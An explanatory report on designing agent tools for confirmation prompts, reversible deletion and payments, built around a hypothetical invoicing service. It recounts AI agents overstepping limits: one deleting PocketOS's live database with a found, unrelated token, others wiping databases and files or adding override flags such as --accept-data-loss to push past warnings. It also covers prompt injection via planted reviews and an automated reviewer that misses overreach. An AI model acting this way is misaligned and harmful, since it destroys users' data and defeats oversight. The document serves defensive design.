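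A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and linked 80 of them to automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code `setup.py` contains to run.

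*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. How closely they checked an agent's actions depended on the risk, but also on how much they trusted the agent and how pressed for time they were. The paper concludes that a host shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A bookkeeper who has approved nine reminders in a row may have read only the first two, so her approvals don't show that she no longer wants to be asked.

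People do better when the question is about something they understand. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some surely wanted a different plan and had no concern about safety, but the rejections show that people are reading the plans.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, offers some evidence from outside software development. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and a second had a model review them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

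Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, which put off most of the decisions that the rules should have saved them from making when tired. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this did not make people more careful with the remaining ones.

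The group that had to approve every action blocked about 60%, far better than Anthropic's testers. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which concerned ordinary consequences instead of shell commands. Billwright's prompts can also describe ordinary consequences. The bookkeeper has a better chance of catching a wrong refund if the prompt reads "Refund $1,200 to Harbour Café, which has not complained?" than if it shows `issue_refund` followed by an invoice number.

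### Reviewers and sandboxes

If people approve nearly everything, it may be better not to ask them. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A model may soon approve the calls to Billwright instead of the bookkeeper.

In the version Anthropic first described, the reviewer read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results that tools returned. This keeps text planted in those results away from the reviewer. But when the agent makes a call to cancel `INV-2041`, the reviewer can't tell what that invoice is, or whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger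 but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many developers who build autonomous agents prefer a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, these developers regard confirmation prompts as friction. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it avoids approval fatigue. But someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation.

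For a coding agent working on a copy of some files, a sandbox is probably better than frequent confirmation prompts. A sandbox helps much less with Billwright, because a refund changes Billwright's system and the client's bank account, both outside any sandbox the studio could put around its agent. Billwright could offer a test company with invented invoices where agents can practise, but the agent eventually has to work on the real books. For the few calls that can do lasting harm there, a person's approval is still worth having, provided the vendor asks rarely and in plain words.

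### Approving the exact action

An approval is useful only if the action that runs is the one the person approved. Otherwise, the bookkeeper could agree to a $120 refund while the server carries out one for $1,200, perhaps because the model corrected a figure after asking for approval and before making the final call. According to *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the system must check, before anything takes effect, that the call, its important inputs and its effects are all authorised for the same action.

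The paper puts this check in the host, but a vendor can apply the same rule on its server. For a refund, Billwright could proceed as follows:

1. When the model proposes the refund, the server saves a record of the exact action, including the tool, the invoice, the amount, the recipient and the current version of the invoice.
2. It shows the bookkeeper a description that it has written from this record and its own database. The model's summary of what it is about to do plays no part.
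3. Her approval applies to that record alone. It works once and expires after a short time.
4. Just before paying, the server compares the call with the record and checks that the invoice has not changed. If anything differs, it refuses and asks her again.

The last step is easy to overlook with elicitation, because the host resends the whole call with the answer. The server therefore receives the inputs twice and should not assume that they match. It must also tie the question to the user who started the request, so that one employee's approval cannot release another's refund. Payment systems can also require the approval to be signed.

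An "always allow" button can't satisfy this rule, because the user approves calls before their inputs exist. That is acceptable for creating drafts. Billwright should itself ask the user to confirm each refund, even if the host is set to always allow refunds.

Even a perfectly matched approval covers only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user has ruled out, and that a person who reviews them one at a time won't notice. Suppose the studio's owner requires a phone call before any client gets back more than $500. Over an afternoon, the agent proposes three $200 refunds to the same client, each with a sensible reason, and the bookkeeper approves them one by one. The paper proposes organising the evidence around what the next action would bring about, given everything that has already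 happened. On Billwright's approval page, the third request would then read "Refund $200 to Harbour Café, bringing today's total to $600", with the owner's limit beside it.

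## How should deletion be offered?

People approve some deletions without reading the request, and some agents delete without asking, so vendors also have to plan for unwanted deletions. They can do a lot about these because they hold the data and decide when to destroy it permanently.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database.

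According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, published the next day, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send one `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the live data in nine seconds.

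Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so those seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

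When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway agrees with most of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted the volume immediately, with no undo.

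Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and says that Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab accepts that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be largely right, since the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, whereas Crane needed one that limited it to managing domains.

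The backups had also survived. Railway keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have set up none, and the API call had only made them look unavailable. By April 27 Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026). PocketOS had already gone more than a day without its data. By the time of Leib's report, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, a level of attention other customers can't count on.

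Cooper first said that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but his staff had told another customer that month that the call worked this way. On April 13, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through `volumeDelete` and losing live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Nobody in the thread mentioned an agent. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, so it is unclear whether Railway could have recovered this customer's data as well.

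### Railway's case for undo

Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose to let users undo deletions instead. Its *Changelog #0288* announced that deletions through the API now also take effect after 48 hours, and the company delays deleting backups too.

Abdelwahab argues that an agent's reading of its task can drift, and that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. He therefore wants vendors to "make the destructive thing slow" and to separate permanent deletion as far as possible from a single click.

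Many customers have scripts that call `volumeDelete` and expect it to work. A new confirmation step would break those scripts, but undo would not, because the call still returns success immediately while the deletion itself is delayed. Undo also works with every host, including those that never prompt the user.

Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails after the PocketOS incident, but the undo window does far more to prevent a repeat. Railway's *Guardrails* documentation lists three policies, which restrict public web addresses, public network connections and the sources of deployed code. None restricts deletion, and only customers on certain spending plans can use them.

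### How soft delete works

A soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a delay. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps behind the dashboard's version:

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up.
2. It marks the volume with the time at which it will destroy the data.
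3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits for 48 hours or until someone cancels.
5. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it disconnects the volume, destroys the data on disk and clears the records.

If something fails along the way, the server removes the mark and reports the error. This works well for a fault during the wait, because the data stays in place. However, the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay or lacks certain details. Delaying every deletion by default would be safer, because a forgotten setting would then waste some storage instead of destroying a database.

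Forty-eight hours is also rather short. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a business that closes for the weekend could miss the whole window. A week seems a better minimum for live data. Billwright's 30 days suits invoices, which a bookkeeper may not look at again until the end of the month.

The agent must not be able to shorten the wait before deleted invoices are permanently erased. Billwright could offer `delete_invoices` and `restore_invoices` as tools while keeping "delete permanently" and the setting for the length of the wait on its website. The email should go to the studio's owner, since the agent might not tell anyone about the deletion.

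### What soft delete misses

An undo window doesn't prevent an outage. Even with one, the rental companies would have been without their bookings until somebody noticed the deletion and restored the volume.

It also covers only the operation the vendor built it for. In early May, docrocket-mad told Railway in a forum post, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, that a database command had destroyed a business's bookings, customer list and financial records. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same disaster backups. Someone on the forum replied that the volume was intact and that Railway couldn't reverse a command run inside the database. Only the customer has described the loss, and the post doesn't say whether an agent ran the command.

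In another thread that month, *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a volume by accident. According to the reply, the 48-hour window applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it.

A vendor therefore has to look for every way data can be lost. If Billwright protects `delete_invoices` but lets `update_invoice` set every amount to zero, an agent can still ruin the billing records. Keeping earlier versions of each invoice would protect against both.

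Restoring a deleted invoice doesn't recall the cancellation notice sent to the client, so messages need a different approach. Billwright could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes to give the bookkeeper time to stop them.

Storing deleted data is a smaller problem. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* quotes $0.015 per gigabyte per month for bucket storage, so keeping 1,000 gigabytes for 30 days would cost $15. Faster disks cost more, and an agent that creates and discards test databases all day could run up a larger bill. The vendor could let the deployer mark such databases as temporary at creation, and keep them for less time after deletion.

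### Staged changes

Railway's dashboard can also collect changes and apply them only when someone presses "Deploy". If a user removes a database and edits two settings, Railway lists all three changes with the differences from the current setup, and the user can discard any of them.

A combined list of proposed deletions can reveal mistakes that are hard to spot one call at a time. For example, an agent might propose deleting an old service and then a database that looks unused but that another service still needs. Staging suits work that already has a release step, such as a software update, but it would be tedious for a bookkeeper who wants to remove one draft invoice.

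Staging adds a human check only if the agent can't release its own changes. Railway's hosted MCP server includes a tool called `accept-deploy`, which commits staged changes and deploys them. Railway labels it as destructive and relies on the host to ask the user to confirm, which many hosts don't do. Billwright should keep the release button on its website.

The list can also go out of date. If a client pays an invoice after the agent has staged it for deletion, Billwright should remove the invoice from the list or ask for a new review.

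### A preview that does nothing

A preview, often called a dry run, shows what a command would do without carrying it out. If the PocketOS agent mistook the volume for test data, a preview showing that it belonged to the live system might have corrected the mistake.

Suppose the agent plans to delete the sixty March invoices that it has wrongly identified as duplicates. Billwright's preview could return this:

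```json
{
  "would_delete": 60,
  "already_sent_to_clients": 60,
  "due_date_differs_from_match": 60,
  "restore_until": "2027-01-04"
}
```

Invoices are unlikely to be duplicates if clients have already received them and each has its own due date. The model could detect this, and so could the bookkeeper if the host shows her the result.

The preview should be a separate tool that can't delete anything, so that the model can't turn a preview into a deletion by changing one input. It should also use the same code as the real deletion to select invoices, or the two may over time start to select different invoices. The version of Railway's MCP server that runs on the user's own machine returns a preview before it deletes a volume and then requires `confirm: true`, but that input doesn't prove that a person has agreed.

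### Backups that the agent can't reach

Backups cover losses that soft delete misses, such as damage from a bad command inside a database, provided that the agent can't destroy the backups too. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted an Amazon-hosted database and its snapshots.

A safer arrangement needs two credentials. The backup program gets one that can add new copies to a separate account but can't change or delete old ones. A person keeps the other, which can delete copies, but only after they reach a set age enforced by the storage service. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes part of this arrangement for one of its storage products. The product keeps backups in "vaults" apart from the volume, so they remain if someone deletes the volume, and it can also block deletion of the backups themselves.

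Railway has only partly done this. In its current guide, it warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that only offsite exports survive if someone deletes the volume or the project. It then shows customers how to export the database every night to a Railway storage bucket, but tells them to create the bucket in the same project, where a token like Crane's could probably delete it too. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is better for this purpose.

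Railway's tools for agents have a similar gap. The hosted MCP server lists no tool for deleting a volume, but it does list `delete-service-backup`. Restoring an older volume backup also removes all the newer ones, so an agent that tries to repair its own mistake could make it worse.

Point-in-time recovery is a safer kind of restore to give an agent. The database continuously copies a log of its changes to separate storage, and Railway can replay that log up to the moment before a mistake. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, this creates a new database and leaves the original unchanged. Customers can go back about four weeks with PostgreSQL and seven days with MySQL, but only if they turned the feature on beforehand. However, the new database holds a credential that can write to the original's archive, so a careless agent working on the copy could damage the backups.

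A backup that nobody has tested may not work. Railway advises customers to practise a restore and write down how long it took and how old the data was, which would have been useful for PocketOS to know before the deletion.

### Data that must really go

Some deletions must be permanent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay" when someone makes a valid request, and normally to report back within a month. If Billwright followed a 30-day undo window with four weeks of archived changes, a deleted client's details could survive for 58 days.

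Billwright therefore needs a separate erasure function that skips the undo window. It also needs a list of what it has erased, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring those records back. Regulators differ on how quickly data must be erased from backups.

Erasing a client's records on request is a poor fit for an agent. Tax law may require the studio to keep a client's invoices for years even after the client asks for erasure, so someone has to decide which records the request covers. These requests are also rare enough for a person to handle on the website.

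### Removing the command

Prisma, which makes tools for managing databases from code, went further and removed its most dangerous command. As Madden explains, `prisma migrate reset` wiped a whole database so that developers could start over. Older versions of Prisma even suggested it when a database got into a state they couldn't handle.

Warnings didn't solve this. When a warning stopped a command that was running without a person present, the error message included the option that would override it, such as `--accept-data-loss`, so an agent trying to finish its task could add it. Madden cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted because a settings file pointed at the live database.

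Prisma 8, presented in July 2026, has no reset command. Developers edit a description of the database they want, and `db update` makes the real one match. If this would destroy data and nobody is there to confirm, the command stops and lists the exact losses, such as one column or one table. An agent can still add `-y` to accept them, but this covers only the losses in the current plan. To empty the database, the agent would first have to empty the description, which a reviewer could see.

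Prisma 8 also records which version of the description each database matches, and it runs a planned change only on databases at the version the change was planned for. This catches many mix-ups between test and live databases, but not when both are at the same version.

An agent that has the database password can bypass all of this by connecting directly. Prisma acknowledges the problem and plans a service that would make the changes itself, so the agent would never need the password.

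Removing a command works best when each legitimate use has a safer replacement. A Billwright customer who wants to start over could create a new test company, so no agent needs a tool that empties an existing one.

### Would undo have helped elsewhere?

In late July, a developer reported that every table in a live Supabase database was empty ten minutes into an agent session. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, had confused the live database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Madden links the loss to a feature of older Prisma versions that wipes a second, temporary database on every run, and wipes a real one if someone enters the wrong address, but he doesn't show that this was the cause. Point-in-time recovery probably would have helped, but an undo window for deleted databases wouldn't have, because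 the database still existed and only its contents were gone.

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another loss, this one on a developer's own computer. He wrote on Reddit in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test area contained 614 folders that were links to his working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. Nobody else has confirmed his account.

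A delete command that moved files to a recycle bin would have saved his files. His version history should also have let him recover them, but the agent deleted the stored copies it relied on, leaving little more than a list of file names. A copy on another machine would have survived.

First reports that an agent deleted data can be wrong. In October, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed a Swedish newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent had deleted the finished episodes of a series. Four days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. In May, the forum post *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026) claimed that Railway's own agent had removed a database's volume. Someone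 replied that the data was still there but that an outage had corrupted it. Vendors should log which user, credential and program requested each deletion so that they can settle such questions quickly.

### Withhold deletion or make it reversible?

Withholding deletion prevents both the outage and the data loss. It is the right choice for functions that people seldom need and can't easily reverse, such as deleting backups, ending an undo window early or closing an account. It is also right for `delete_all_invoices`, because even a reversible version would stop the studio's work until someone restored the data.

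For everyday deletion, a reversible version is usually better. People need to clear out old drafts and real duplicates. An agent without a delete tool might also blank out the records with an update tool, which could be harder to reverse.

Undo also protects data when an agent uses a route the vendor never intended. Nobody had offered the PocketOS agent a tool for deleting volumes, so leaving one off Railway's MCP server would have changed nothing. Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers, lists an unofficial server that deletes volumes through Railway's API. Because Railway put the 48-hour delay in the API, deletions through that server should now be reversible too.

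Billwright should therefore build the undo window into the code that every route shares, before it decides which tools to publish. It could then let agents delete up to 20 invoices per call, with a preview, 30 days to restore them and an email to the owner.

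## How should agents be allowed to spend money?

An undo window works for invoices because Billwright keeps the deleted copy. When an agent makes a payment, the money goes to someone else's account, and getting it back depends on how the agent paid. A buyer can dispute a card purchase with the card's issuer. A bank transfer usually comes back only if the recipient cooperates, and a cryptocurrency transfer, as Stein notes, can cause an immediate and irreversible loss.

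Repeating a call is also more dangerous when the call spends money. Sending the same refund twice pays the client double, whereas deleting the same invoice twice does no extra harm.

### Making a repeated request count once

Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund` for $120. Billwright asks its payment company to send the money, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. Neither Billwright nor the agent can tell whether the refund went through. If the agent tries again, the client may receive $240.

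The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique string that the caller attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with that key, without paying again. If the amount or another input has changed, it returns an error. It doesn't save a result when the inputs fail validation, so the caller can correct them and retry. But it does save server errors, so a caller that keeps getting one should check whether the refund exists before trying a new key.

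The protection depends on what creates the key. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the company's libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, which covers a dropped connection within one call. But if the model sees an error and calls `issue_refund` again, the library treats this as a new request with a new key, and the client is refunded twice. Having the model write the key is no better, since it may write a different one for the second call.

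Billwright should therefore create the key itself when it records the proposed refund, and reuse it for every attempt. A key built from the invoice number and amount would be simpler but would block a second, legitimate $120 refund on the same invoice. Billwright also needs its own permanent record of which refunds it has paid, because Stripe's keys can expire after 24 hours. An agent that has waited two days for approval might repeat a request that Stripe no longer recognises as a repeat.

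### Keys that can do less

An ordinary Stripe secret key lets whoever holds it do anything in the account, including charging customers and issuing refunds. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes an alternative key that carries only the permissions its owner selects. Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, which covers tools for managing a company's cash, describes separate permissions for reading a balance, setting up a recipient and sending money. The studio could therefore let an agent set up new recipients without letting it pay them.

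However, these permissions limit the kinds of action a key can take but do not limit amounts, so a key that can refund $5 can also refund $5,000. Stripe addresses this with a tag that marks a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. Stripe's *API keys* recommends tagged keys for such agents because approval rules apply to them automatically.

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists six actions that need a reviewer's approval by default when an agent requests them using its key: refunds, subscription cancellations, outbound payments, outbound transfers, payouts and currency conversions. An administrator can change these rules, for example to require approval only above a certain amount or after a certain number of requests in a given period. An administrator can also block an action outright.

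A threshold on the amount of each refund would miss the three $200 refunds to Harbour Café, because each is below the owner's $500 limit even though they total $600. A limit on the number of requests might catch the third, but it would also stop three harmless $5 refunds. None of Stripe's example conditions adds up the money paid to one client, so Billwright would have to keep that total itself.

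The six defaults also leave out changes to bank account details, a high-risk function in Billwright's table. Administrators can add a rule for these changes, and should do so before giving an agent any permission that involves payouts.

Stripe also runs an MCP server, which from December 2026 accepts only agent-tagged keys or a user's own login and no longer takes full-access secret keys, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. One of its tools, `stripe_api_write`, can make many kinds of changes, from creating a coupon to issuing a refund. A host that asks for approval tool by tool can't distinguish a coupon from a refund, so Stripe adds its own check. When an agent connected through a user's login tries to issue a refund, send money, move it between balances or convert currency, the user has to approve the action on Stripe's website.

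This is a good design for a vendor that wants to offer a broad tool, because the check is tied to the action and works with any host. But `setup_recipient` doesn't require this check, so a fake invoice could lead an agent to register a thief's bank account under a real supplier's name. The later payment still needs approval, but that helps only if the approver checks the account number as well as the name. Stripe also lists no confirmation for cancelling a subscription when the agent uses a person's login, although cancelling with an agent's key needs approval by default.

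Stripe also partly protects against forgotten credentials like the one the PocketOS agent found. If nobody has used a key to move money or change a payout destination for more than 180 days, Stripe may block the key from those actions until someone restores its access.

### A credential for one purchase

Restricted keys suit an agent that works inside a company's own account. An agent that shops has to hand something to a seller, and a full card number would let anyone who obtained it keep spending. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard from OpenAI and Stripe, replaces the card number with a credential for a single purchase. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, whose examples use the version of January 30, 2026, sets out the central step. A purchase runs as follows:

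1. The agent's application opens a checkout session with the seller, which identifies its payment company.
2. The application sends the card details to that company with an "allowance", which names the seller, the checkout session, the currency, the maximum amount and an expiry time.
3. The payment company stores the card and returns a token that works only once.
4. The application gives the token to the seller, which uses it to charge the card.

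Several payment companies support this. Adyen describes such tokens, as does Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, and Worldpay offers them for guest card payments. Stripe's version, the shared payment token, is in private preview, according to its *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The agent's side can revoke the token at any time. In March, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in instalments, would use Stripe's tokens. Support from payment companies doesn't mean that many people buy this way, and ChatGPT's Instant Checkout is still a trial.

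### Buying a $272 scanner

Suppose the bookkeeper tells an agent to buy one document scanner that works with her Mac, for no more than $300. The agent finds one for $240 at an invented shop, Larkfield Office. With $20 tax and $12 delivery, the total is $272. The application requests a token with this allowance, in which the amount is in cents:

```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 27200,
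  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_481",
  "merchant_id": "larkfield_office",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T15:30:00Z"
}
```

The table shows what the token does about eight possible problems.

| Problem | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield adds a fee and tries to charge $289 | Refused | The cap is $272 |
| Larkfield charges the card twice | Second charge refused | The token works once |
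| A thief uses the token at another shop | Refused | It names Larkfield |
| Larkfield tries to charge the card a day late | Refused | The token has expired |
| The scanner doesn't work with a Mac | Paid | The token doesn't describe the goods |
| The agent puts two scanners in the basket, for $532 | Paid | The application sets the cap from the basket |
| A planted product review sends the agent to a fake shop | Paid | The token names whichever shop the agent chose |
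| The confirmation gets lost and the agent starts a new checkout | Paid twice, $544 in all | Each checkout gets its own token |

The token prevents misuse after the agent has chosen what to buy and where, but it doesn't prevent a bad choice, because the application copies the agent's choices into the allowance. In Stripe's documentation, the agent's side likewise sets the maximum to match the total.

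Raising the cap to the bookkeeper's $300 would stop the two-scanner basket but also let Larkfield charge an extra $28. The application should instead keep both limits. It can set each token's cap to the basket total, refuse any basket that exceeds the remaining budget, and subtract each purchase from that budget. Only $28 would be left after the first scanner, so the accidental second order would fail as well.

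Ordinary code, not the model, should convert prices into the protocol's units. The protocol uses cents for dollar amounts but whole yen for yen amounts, so an agent that multiplied a yen price by 100, as it would a dollar price, would set a spending cap 100 times too high.

### Mandates that carry the instructions

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sends the buyer's instructions with the payment so that others can check them. The version Google released in April 2026, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy the goods in the basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a code computed from the seller's signed version of the basket, so neither works for a different one.

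If the bookkeeper is present, she sees the finished basket and approves both mandates. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she approves "open" mandates that set limits, such as one scanner for at most $300. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular basket, and the seller and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the basket fits her limits. A language model must not run the screen where she gives her approval, because it could show her one thing and have her sign another.

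AP2 would stop the $532 basket even if the agent's application had no budget check, because the other companies involved in the purchase can see the limit. Checking that the scanner works with a Mac is harder, because someone first has to define that condition in a form software can test. AP2 would allow a purchase from the fake shop unless the bookkeeper's limits named the shops she trusts.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of this version, similarly concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated what the agent read before signing. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. There is little evidence yet of how the protocol performs with real shoppers.

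AP2 relies on the agent not to buy twice on one approval, which seems like a mistake. Its rule is that an agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule. The companies that verify mandates should keep their own record of what the user's approval has already paid for.

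### What the card networks offer

Mastercard and Visa are building their own ways for agents to pay. On September 17, Mastercard launched a virtual card that a person can give to an agent, which can then buy things online without asking each time. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cardholder can limit spending, restrict retailers or require approval before checkout. Mastercard also keeps a record, called Verifiable Intent, of who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. Visa says it is still deploying its equivalent, Intelligent Commerce.

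Both networks have released products for managing the risks of agents. They are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). A common standard would help sellers, who might otherwise have to recognise agents differently for each network.

Few consumers so far want agents to buy things with full autonomy. Sataua cites a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers, commissioned by the payment software company ACI Worldwide. Only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set. Business demand could be much higher, since people may enjoy choosing clothes more than bookkeepers enjoy ordering office supplies.

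### Draft the payment or let the agent pay?

A vendor can avoid many of these problems by letting the agent prepare a payment that a person releases. Stripe's approval rules for agents' keys work this way. When the agent requests a refund, Stripe returns an approval-required error and sends the request to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund itself. If nobody approves it within 14 days, the request expires.

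When an agent uses a person's login on Stripe's MCP server, the process is clumsier. The user has 24 hours to approve the refund on the website. Stripe then gives the agent an approval token, and the user has to tell the agent to try again. It is better for the vendor to store the original request and complete it once the user approves, because the agent doesn't have to be running and can't get the amount wrong on a retry. As with any approval, the vendor should check just before paying that nothing relevant has changed.

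Reviewing an agent's draft payments takes a person's time and can cause approval fatigue, and some payments can't wait. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong when a payer approves a set of alternatives in advance and leaves the agent unattended.

In a version of their example, the studio owes four freelancers $1,200, $400, $400 and $400. The bookkeeper knows that one of them might switch to a new bank account, so she approves an old and a new account for each and allows one switch. The freelancer owed $1,200 later switches. An attacker who controls the agent can pay that freelancer's old account and send the other three payments to new accounts. All $2,400 then goes to the wrong accounts, although the bookkeeper had approved them all as possibilities.

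A dollar limit on payments to new accounts doesn't prevent this. The limit has to be at least $1,200 so that the largest payment can switch, and the three $400 payments together fit under it. Allowing only one payment to a new account works better:

- worst loss with a $1,200 limit: $1,200 + (3 × $400) = $2,400
- worst loss with a limit of one new account: $1,200 + $400 = $1,600

The example shows the second rule at its best, because a third is the largest saving possible under the paper's formula for four payments with one permitted switch. In tests with more varied batches, the saving was between about 10% and 17%, and in another set it was under 3%. No rule can remove the remaining $1,600 if every approved plan must go through and the system can't identify the current one. If the system can verify the current plan before sending each payment, the worst loss falls to zero. A final check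 is therefore much more useful than a more sophisticated limit, provided the payment can wait for it.

For routine bills, combining drafting with a small allowance often makes sense. Suppose the studio pays 40 bills a month, 25 of them to six regular suppliers at an average of $30 each. The bookkeeper could let the agent pay those six suppliers up to $50 per bill and $1,000 a month, and release the other 15 payments herself. The agent would handle about $750 a month on its own. An attacker who took control of it could spend at most $1,000 a month, and only on payments to companies that would probably return the money. This works only if the agent can't add a supplier or change a supplier's bank account.

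Refunds need similar limits. Billwright should send them only to the account or card that paid, and never refund more than the client paid. By default, it should hold each refund until a person approves it. A customer with many small refunds could let the agent issue those below a set amount without approval, up to a daily total for each client.

### Who bears the loss?

Payment law mostly depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. A thief with a stolen token clearly has no authority, but the answer is less clear when an agent the customer chose to use buys something she never asked for.

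In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use doesn't count as unauthorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder. For debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, Regulation E sets a limit of $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card promptly, and higher limits if she delays. These limits don't cover payments by someone to whom she gave the means of access, until she tells the bank to stop them. If she gives her card to a human assistant who overspends, she normally bears the loss, but whether the same applies to software is unsettled.

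The European Union's Payment Services Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace, generally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment. The customer bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment is authorised if she consented to it, but the directive doesn't settle whether approving an agent in advance counts as consent to everything the agent then buys.

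The table summarises the position for consumers.

| Case | US credit card | US debit card or electronic transfer | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen credential | Customer, up to $50 | Customer, up to $50 if she reports it promptly | Customer, usually up to €50 |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Unsettled | Possibly the customer, but unsettled | Unsettled |
| The agent stays within its instructions but chooses badly | Customer, unless the goods differ from what the seller promised | Customer, unless the seller gives a refund | Customer, who can usually return online purchases within 14 days |

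The studio has less protection than a consumer because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts and EU banks can agree on different terms with business customers. The studio's contracts with its bank and with Billwright may therefore matter more than any of these limits.

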